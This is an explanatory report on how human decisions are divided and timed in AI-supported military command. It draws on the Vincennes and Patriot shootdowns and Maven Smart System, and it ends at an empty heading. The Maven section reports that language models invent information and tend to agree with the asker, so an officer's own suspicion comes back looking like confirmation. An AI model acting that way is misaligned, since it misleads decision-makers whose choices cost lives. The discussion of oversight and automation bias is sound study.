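# Human decision-making levels and timing in AI-supported military command

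## How military decisions are divided and timed, and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence and sensor data, propose targets and draft plans. Human commanders still hold the authority to decide, but the software changes what they decide on. An officer who once judged a single vehicle on a video feed may now approve a ranked list of forty vehicles, or set the score above which a detection counts as a target. The timing of the decision also changes. It may come seconds before an attack, or days or months earlier, when someone sets a rule that later events will trigger.

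The practice runs from the air-defence systems of the 1980s to the Iran campaign of 2026. Most of the terms used to describe it are older than the current software and come from military doctrine (the guidance armed forces write for their own commanders) and engineers' research on automation.

### Levels of war and the work of a staff

Soldiers divide war into three levels. The strategic level concerns the aims of a nation or an alliance. The tactical level concerns single engagements, such as an artillery battery firing on a rocket launcher. The operational level lies between them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) defines it as the level at which headquarters plan, conduct and sustain the campaigns that serve strategic objectives. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, find that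 commanders are most interested in AI at the operational level, because officers there must combine a lot of information quickly and lives depend on the result.

Commanders at that level work with a staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American manual on targeting, sets out who does what in a headquarters that combines several armed services. One directorate assesses the enemy, another runs current operations, and others handle supply and longer-range plans. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how troops may use force.

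Much of the staff's work is preparing choices for the commander. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for software that drafts military plans, breaks planning into four steps. The staff analyse the mission, develop several courses of action (possible plans for reaching the aim), and test them through wargames, simulations and risk assessments. The commander then picks one. A commander who picks from three courses of action also accepts the staff's decision to drop all the others, as commanders did long before software wrote any of the options.

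Commanders also decide how much to leave to their subordinates. Under mission command, superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* describes an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralizes execution appropriate to the situation". In NATO doctrine, superiors remain responsible for their subordinates' actions and must explain the purpose clearly, so that subordinates can act sensibly when events depart from the plan.

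### The targeting cycle

Armies find, check, choose, strike and assess targets in a repeating sequence called the targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases, which may overlap. First, the commander issues objectives and guidance. Staff then develop and prioritise targets, and in the third phase they assess which available weapons and other capabilities suit each one. In the fourth, the commander decides and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out their missions. Finally, analysts assess the effects, and their findings inform the next cycle.

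Much of the human decision-making happens in the commander's opening guidance, well before anyone is considering a particular target. In this guidance, the commander sets priorities and criteria for identifying targets, states which actions forces may take against them, and names any other officers who may approve the target list.

A deliberate target is one that staff study and approve in advance and that forces strike as part of a plan. A dynamic target is one that they find, or that becomes urgent, too late for the normal plan. The distinction is one of timing, so the same bridge can be either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff split each category again:

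- Scheduled targets are deliberate targets with a fixed time of attack.
- On-call targets are deliberate targets for which staff plan the action and leave the time open.
- Unscheduled targets are known to the staff, but nobody selected them for the current cycle, so an attack on them is dynamic.
- Unanticipated targets are on no list, because nobody expected to find them.

Dynamic targeting usually covers the current 24-hour period. The same general intelligence standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff might describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. The human decision about an on-call target has two stages. Staff study the target ahead of time, and somebody later confirms that it has appeared.

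The urgency of a decision does not simply determine how senior the decision-maker is. Only the joint force commander, who directs the whole operation, may designate a "time-sensitive target", one so dangerous or so fleeting that forces may have to strike at once. A mobile ballistic missile is the standard example, because the staff know that it exists but not where it is. The commander, as the most senior officer in the theatre, accepts the risk early, and a much smaller group then acts quickly on that decision.

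### Where software enters

Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force reduced all such activity to a loop: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot or a headquarters takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses what to do and acts, then observes the result and begins again. Militaries value completing the loop quickly because a slower enemy responds to a situation that has already changed. NATO's doctrine also treats an opponent's loop as a target, since forces can mislead or disrupt the opponent at any point in it.

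Engineers arrived at a similar division for machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages in the same system. A headquarters might automate all of the gathering and most of the analysis, but leave the choice entirely to people. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, an officer who makes the whole decision may still depend on a machine for all the information behind it.

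*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s. Early versions used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, whereas developers now train many systems on data. In Boyd's terms, the software assembles a picture of the battlefield for the observing and orienting steps, then generates and ranks options for the deciding step. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, gives examples of descriptive and prescriptive outputs. A descriptive output might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive one might give 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommend a strike with long-range artillery.

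There is no settled definition of an AI decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET report, define one by six functions:

- Ingest: the software takes in data of many kinds, from sensor reports to social media, and organises them into a continuously updated store.
- Generate: it produces information to suit each user's role. An air defender sees threatening aircraft and the units that could intercept them, while a supply planner sees which batteries will soon run short of ammunition.
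- Enable: users can build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- Automate: it performs steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending a fire order in the correct format.
- Share: it gives other authorised users access to the store, with filters for secrecy and need.
- Interface: it exchanges data directly with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

Automating the steps that follow a decision shortens the time between the decision and its effect. On Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, an officer's approval is enough to send an artillery unit the target and the order to fire. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) defines AI-supported decision-making as cases in which a person uses AI to make a decision. This excludes the physical control of weapons, such as the final guidance of a missile.

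### The ladder of abstraction

A person's decision can be more or less general. In an invented example, an army wants to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers on the far bank of a river. Software analyses drone video and radar, and gives each vehicle it detects a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a launcher. People can make decisions at any of five levels of generality.

| What a human decides | In the river case | Typical moment | What the decision covers |
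|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Strike this truck at the crossroads | Minutes before | One vehicle |
| A ranked list | Strike the first 12 of tonight's 40 candidates | Hours before | 12 vehicles |
| A threshold | Treat every detection above 0.9 as a target | That morning | However many the sensors find that day |
| A standing rule on behaviour | Strike any vehicle that launches a rocket and then drives off | Days before | Vehicles that no sensor has yet seen |
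| A plan | Destroy the launchers first, then cross at the northern bridge | Weeks before | Every strike, and the crossing too |

The level above the plan is the aim, such as holding the far bank by winter. Higher-level decisions settle more cases and usually come earlier, because a rule has to exist before the cases it governs. But staff may approve a single building as a target months before a strike, and a commander can change a threshold in the middle of a battle.

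A small change at a high level of command can have large effects. Suppose 60 detections a day score above 0.9, and 54 of them are launchers. If the commander lowers the threshold to 0.8, 150 detections qualify, of which 120 are launchers. The change adds 66 launchers to the day's targets, along with 24 other vehicles, perhaps buses or farm lorries, that nobody looked at when deciding to lower the threshold.

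How an officer can check a decision also depends on its level. To check a decision about one truck, the officer can look at the picture. To check a threshold, the officer needs an error rate from earlier detections and some reason to think that today's traffic resembles last month's. A plan depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do, which is much less reliable than a picture or an error rate. Probasco and colleagues report that few combat models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics, and that some uncertainty always remains. For example, a thousand tosses can show that a coin is fair, but nobody can use them to predict the next toss.

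Commanders routinely make general decisions in war, and mission command depends on them. With AI, software may fill in the detail instead of a subordinate. A lieutenant who knows the purpose of an order to strike departing vehicles can recognise that one of them is a passing ambulance and hold fire. Software applies the rule to whatever its sensors measure, so the ambulance may be struck if nobody wrote an exception into the rule and nobody reviews the result.

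The ladder is also separate from the levels of war. For example, a captain can make a general decision at the tactical level by setting a threshold for one battery, and a head of government can make a specific decision by approving the killing of one named person.

### Review time

Where people do check recommendations one by one, simple arithmetic limits how closely they can look. Let R be the number of reviewers on duty, H the hours that each of them works, and N the number of recommendations that arrive in that period. The average time available for each is

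t = R × H / N

Four reviewers on ten-hour shifts have 40 hours between them. With 60 detections above the threshold, they can spend 40 minutes on each. At the lower threshold, with 150 detections, they can spend 16 minutes on each. If new sensors then raise the count tenfold, to 1,500, they have 96 seconds for each, and the headquarters would need 100 reviewers to get back to 40 minutes.

These figures are maximums, reached only if reviewers take no breaks, do nothing else, and never need a second opinion. Requiring two people to check every target halves the figures. Recommendations also arrive in bursts. If half of the 1,500 come in a single hour, the four reviewers have about 19 seconds for each.

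The formula measures time but not the quality of the review. Good software can put the relevant images and records on one screen, so a reviewer may learn more in five minutes than an earlier one did in twenty. If the number of recommendations stays the same, faster analysis leaves more time for judgment. Militaries, however, tend to want speed for its own sake. The ICRC cites Holland Michel's finding that, by some estimates, some target searches and analyses could be cut from hours to minutes, and others from minutes to seconds. It asks commanders to protect time for deliberation and notes that "tactical patience", deliberately slowing the tempo, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

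### Humans in and on the loop

Officials often answer worries about such systems by promising a "human in the loop". This usually means that the system takes no action until a person approves it, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person steps in. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the metaphor hides more than it conveys. It comes from remote control, where signals run from sensors to an operator and commands run back to the machine. A decision system has no such circuit, and the phrase doesn't specify what the person sees or whether an intervention would change anything. Their objection fits the river case well, since "in the loop" describes both an officer who studies one truck for 40 minutes and an officer who clears 375 detections in a ten-hour shift, at 96 seconds each.

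Having a person involved also does not guarantee a better result. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and brought gains otherwise.

Two opposite errors, automation bias and algorithm aversion, can produce such losses. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a reviewer approves a bus as a target because it scored 0.93. Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance the "misuse" of automation and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. The ICRC adds that people are especially prone to it when the output matches what they already expect. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a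 machine's advice even though it is correct, or more reliable than the alternative, as when a reviewer rejects a real launcher because yesterday's alert was false.

Approval rates alone do not show whether review is good or bad. Of the 60 detections above 0.9, six are wrong. A reviewer who catches all six approves 90 per cent of the list, as does one who rejects six vehicles at random. Distinguishing between them requires a record of what the vehicles turned out to be, and such records are often poor in war.

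Software design affects the risk that users will approve an AI system's output without properly assessing it. Holland Michel describes systems that merge several analyses into one output, replacing a process in which a person took part in each step. The user can only approve or reject the whole output, and in effect judges only whether to trust the system. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap.

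Four questions therefore apply to every case from the 1980s to 2026: what did a human decide, when, with what information on the screen, and who answered for the result? The first three are easy to answer for the river crossing. A commander chose the number 0.8 at six in the morning, using a table of the previous week's hits and errors. If a bus burns at noon, the fourth is harder to answer, because the commander who set the number, the reviewer who had 96 seconds and the officer who sent the order each made part of the decision. The ICRC holds that legal responsibility rests with people and cannot pass to a computer program, but this does not settle which of the three is responsible.

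## Aegis and Patriot: deciding the firing rule before the attack

Missile attacks leave very little time for a fresh decision. The time available is roughly the distance the missile travels between being detected and reaching the last point where firing at it is still useful, divided by its speed. A missile flying at 600 knots covers ten nautical miles a minute. If a ship's radar detects it 20 miles away and the crew must fire before it comes within 5 miles, they have 90 seconds to identify it and decide whether to fire.

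Two American air-defence systems of the 1980s, Aegis on warships and Patriot on land, deal with this by having people make part of the decision before an attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe both as incorporating expert systems, software that follows rules written by specialists. Both can engage aircraft and missiles automatically once operators switch that function on.

Several people set the rules in advance. Engineers program the criteria the computer uses to classify an object on radar, senior commanders issue the rules of engagement, and unit commanders choose the operating mode. When an aircraft appears, its treatment depends heavily on the rules they have already set.

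### Operating modes and the power to stop a launch

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in Army air defence, describes Patriot's modes in *Patriot Wars*. The modes differ mainly in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Setting | If nobody acts | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing fires | Identify the target and fire |
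| Patriot, semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Authorise the launch |
| Patriot, automatic, launchers ready | The system fires | Halt the engagement |
| Patriot, automatic, launchers on standby | Nothing fires | Return a launcher to ready, which lets the system fire |

Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. But the automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, giving them few chances to influence how the software handles an engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of automated weapons are largely fixed once a system enters service.

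Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentifying a target is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, units were instructed not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for a person to direct step by step. Hawley argues that the Army became complacent after the war and relied on the mode too readily.

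Aegis crews can also combine automatic and human control. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, one close-range gun was in automatic anti-aircraft mode with a "hold fire" setting on. To fire the long-range missiles that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an officer ordered the engagement, an operator pressed "firing authorize", and the captain turned a key.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the shootdown from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The United States was escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, revised rules of engagement made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was already fighting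 Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time.

- 06:47: The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, following a standing instruction.
- 06:50: The identification supervisor reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another operator attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft on the ship's large screens.
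- 06:51: The ship announced that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The regional task force commander agreed, but told the crew to warn it first. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement.
- 06:52: The aircraft reached 20 miles and Rogers held fire.
- 06:53: An operator began reporting that the aircraft was losing height.
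- 06:54: Rogers turned the key. The missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, killing all of the roughly 290 people aboard.

The ship's own recordings contradicted much of what the crew believed.

| | Recorded data | What crew members believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as used by Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
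| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.37 miles from its centre | Off the usual commercial path and moving to attack |

Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The investigators traced the false code to the identification equipment. After the supervisor selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas, the zone in which the equipment received replies stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the airliner. The equipment probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there.

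They could not fully explain the altitude reports. The operator may have confused altitude with range, and Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to an expected story.

The large screens could not show altitude in real time. Small readouts at individual consoles did, but Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on what his air-warfare officer told him. That officer passed on the false reports without checking the readout in front of him. The investigators could not recover the data that would show what the senior officers had displayed on their screens.

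Rogers also practised "command by negation", under which subordinates proceed unless their superior objects. He therefore supervised his officers much as a Patriot operator supervises software. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

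The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching during a battle and had not answered warnings. Even without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated it as "assumed hostile". In Crowe's view, the standing rules had done much to determine the outcome before anyone misread the data. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the aircraft harmless, but the comparison is only partial, since one of his reasons was that it was not heading for his ship.

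Some later accounts go further than the investigation. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output, which would make the case an example of algorithm aversion. Crowe wrote, however, that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". That task was left to people. The crew disregarded Aegis's correct measurements of the flight, but Aegis had not classified the aircraft as civilian.

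### What the Navy changed

Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist issued a private letter of censure to the air-warfare officer, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe's first public account had described a diving aircraft outside its normal corridor.

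Fogarty proposed an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted a stronger air-warfare coordinator on the Vincennes and exercises in which some targets imitated airliners. Under the recommendations, radio warnings would include the aircraft's transponder code so that pilots would know whom the ship was addressing. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to displays.

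In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, misidentified an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and shot it down, then narrowly missed a second. The U.S. Navy blamed weak backup among the crew, and too little joint training and poor cohesion in the carrier group. Task & Purpose also reported faults in the ship's identification equipment. This time the inquiry found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

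### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles as a British Tornado descended towards its base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement allowed them to do so in self-defence, and they launched a missile that killed both airmen.

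Engineers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The criteria had in effect set a broad threshold long before the war, and an ordinary landing approach met it.

Other safeguards failed too. The Tornado's encrypted transponder probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery could have checked a simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. Much of the unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had little information about nearby air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

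Commanders then tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

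Hawley disagreed with the official findings about who was at fault. A Central Command summary, described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in the argument, but an independent review supports much of his case.

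That review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. It found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

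If software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties. If it also detected nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false, even though it classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. In the actual record, two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew told only that the system is almost always right has little idea how far to trust it when it signals an attack.

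### Changes to Patriot

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot needed the Air Force's specific approval. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles arrived, so the restriction was not tested. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

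The Army later added oversight to firing decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and similar errors recurred in operational tests when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, new software and displays to support it, and repairs to the encrypted identification system. The head of Britain's Strike Command recommended a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

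The Vincennes crew needed to give more weight to their instruments, and the Patriot crews needed to give less weight to a classification, so general advice to trust the machine more, or less, would not have prevented both kinds of accident. An officer on the Vincennes could check the aircraft's altitude, which was a measurement, by looking at a readout. The Patriot computer inferred "anti-radiation missile" from speed, flight path and a missing transponder reply. To challenge that classification, the crew needed to know how the computer had reached it and to have other information about the aircraft.

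### Written rules and systems that learn

The Patriot computer applied criteria that people had written down, so investigators could compare the Tornado's descent with them and see why it matched. In a system that learns from data, the criteria may be spread across millions of numerical settings that no person chose one by one. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI often fails by producing plausible but false outputs, which are harder to catch than an obvious breakdown. The false missile track in 2003 was also plausible, but engineers could later trace it to interference.

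These accidents cannot show how often a trained system would make mistakes, or whether it would handle an unusual aircraft better than fixed rules did. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning unreliable in ambiguous situations, and a system trained on more varied examples might be less brittle. Air defence is also a narrow task, concerned with moving objects whose height and speed can be measured. Software that proposes buildings or people as targets relies on much less direct evidence, though there is usually more time to review its proposals.

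The experience of supervising Patriot transfers more readily. A general who asked Hawley for help after the shootdowns described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert through long periods when the system works correctly and then understand an unusual case in seconds. More accurate software may lengthen those periods and give the operator even less practice at stepping in.

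## Maven Smart System: from assembling data to choosing on one screen

Intelligence analysts have too much to look at, whereas air-defence crews wait for a few fast objects to appear. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than the available analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

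The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could do the first search. Its best-known product, Maven Smart System, now also ranks the weapons that could strike a target and passes on the order. The system's users often make a decision about a single object, as the captain of the Vincennes did, but software has already picked out, labelled and sorted much of what they see.

### From drone video to a permanent programme

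*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces the project to Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel who persuaded Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work to focus his technology strategy on AI. Work set up a team in April 2017 and put Cukor in charge. The team began with computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Katrina Manson's book on the project, gives the example of five people who watched drone footage all day and still missed a lot.

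Google was an early partner. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, as Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* recounts, and the company chose not to renew its contract in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main partner. By then Cukor wanted to go beyond video search and build a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack it. The idea was controversial within his team, and it moved the project from helping analysts watch video to helping officers choose targets.

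The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, turned the idea into a working system. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told the corps in 2020 to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", according to MeriTalk (2024). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and that one soldier concluded the technology didn't work.

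The corps kept testing the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying them, discarding the unlawful ones, setting priorities and assigning units to fire. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers delivered changes in 90-day cycles, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the system and collect complaints. Kurilla judged progress more by how efficiently the corps handled targets than by software milestones. By August 2024, passing a target digitally to a firing unit took less than a minute, according to a corps general cited by C4ISRNET.

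The war in Ukraine gave the system its first large operational test. In early 2022 the corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian forces. The models performed badly with snow and tanks, so staff gathered more satellite images and pressed the companies to retrain the models overnight. American officers called the results "points of interest" rather than "targets" because the United States did not want to participate directly in the war. The label also split the decision between two armies, since Americans found and described the object and Ukrainians chose whether to fire. In one case the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans identified it.

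Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field, had licences for the system by early 2026. The number of users is less certain. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put it at 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But Manson told Democracy Now! in March 2026 that there were more than 25,000 accounts.

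That month, when American forces were already using the system against Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. Earlier versions had depended largely on temporary and experimental funds. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a related network.

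### From a yellow box to a strike order

The main screen is a map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The system can combine drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. A human analyst then confirms or corrects the label. The map also has Cukor's white dots, which, according to Manson, give an object's elevation and coordinate, what it is, and whether it is friend or foe.

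In the Defense Department's public demonstrations, a user selects one of the detected targets and sees which nearby forces could strike it. An algorithm can propose and rank these forces, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects through the same sensor feeds.

The person at the screen may not have the authority to attack. In the 18th Airborne Corps version, the software sends the attack request up the chain of command for approval and later stores the damage assessment. Because the display varies with each user's job and security clearance, the analyst who confirms a label and the officer who approves the strike may work from different information.

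Staff can use the same map for deliberate and dynamic targets, so these decisions may come days or only minutes before a strike.

### The work that people hand over

Before Maven, staff moved information between systems, and some analysts collected printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from detection to attack had taken "about eight or nine systems" and that people had moved the detections by hand.

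| Step | Before Maven | With Maven | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Consult separate systems one by one | Software merges the feeds on a map | Select the algorithms that process the data |
| Find objects | Watch video and examine images | Software boxes possible targets | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Match a weapon | Compare units and munitions by hand | Software ranks the available forces | Choose one |
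| Get permission | Pass requests along manually | Software routes the request | Approve or refuse |
| Assess the strike | Search for new images | The feeds and earlier assessments are in one place | Judge the damage |

Cukor recalled in an interview that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, which left 3 per cent for analysis. He gave no measurements, but by his estimate an analyst had 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour shift. If software halved the gathering time, the analyst would have more than five hours.

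The Army says it wants to handle more targets in that time. Its leaders hope firing units will be able to make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike. If a cell of 20 people made them all and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

An analyst who gathered printouts by hand knew which system each one came from and could hardly avoid noticing if two systems disagreed. When software merges the sources, the analyst may never learn these details unless the software shows them.

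### What language models add

Computer vision performs narrow tasks, such as detecting whether an image contains a truck. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary English and search documents and detections together. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

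In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, received several proposed courses of action and acted on parts of the plan from the same screen. The scenario was fictional and the features were still only planned. Palantir has since described working tools for analysing uploaded documents, building specialised assistants and checking the rules on sharing secrets with allies.

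These uses bring the software closer to the choice. If a model's output is that the enemy intends to withdraw, an analyst has no image to check and must go back through the reports behind the answer. Manson also notes that language models produce false information and tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who already suspects a withdrawal may therefore get an answer that only repeats the suspicion but looks like independent confirmation.

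Accounts differ on what the models do. Manson says they speed up the steps leading to a decision but do not find targets through computer vision. Air Force Times reports, without naming a source, that Claude, the model from the AI company Anthropic, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If that is right, software produces both the order in which officers consider targets and the first version of the legal argument.

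An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. If, for example, 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift every day, they could spend about 14 minutes on each target at the lower rate and under three at the higher one. Manson argues that the faster pace is eroding the ability to cross-check, even though commanders still make the final decision.

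### What the ranking settles in advance

A ranked list contains a decision about what matters. In an invented example, an officer wants to hit a truck and has two options. A jet can strike in 6 minutes and would use 30 per cent of its remaining fuel. A drone needs 9 minutes and would use 5 per cent. Suppose the software gives each option a penalty, with the lowest penalty ranked first:

penalty = minutes to strike + w × percentage of fuel used

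If w is 0, only speed counts, and the jet comes first with 6 points to the drone's 9. If w is 0.2, the jet scores 12 and the drone 10, so the drone comes first. The officer sees the same truck and the same two aircraft in both cases, but the recommendation depends on the value of w that someone chose, perhaps months earlier.

Factors outside the formula do not affect the order of the list. If the drone carries a smaller warhead and the truck is parked beside houses, the officer has to notice this and overrule the list. CSIS writes that Maven shows civilian populations on the same interface, so the information may be available. But the comparisons it describes from the public demonstrations are by time, distance and fuel. CSIS does not explain how the algorithm weighs these factors or whether the screen preselects the first option. Preselection would make that option easier to accept, because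 the officer could approve it with one click but would need a reason to reject it.

The yellow boxes narrow the choice earlier, because a reviewer who looks only at boxes will never consider an object that scored below the model's threshold. Reviewers can remove a false detection much more easily than they can find an object the model missed.

However, users do not accept everything the system produces. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also found that operators switched off algorithms that became less accurate. This behavior is good evidence against simple automation bias, although it comes from a unit that helped build the system and had engineers available. Neither Probasco nor CSIS reports how often users reject the top-ranked option, which would be a more direct test.

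### How old is a dot?

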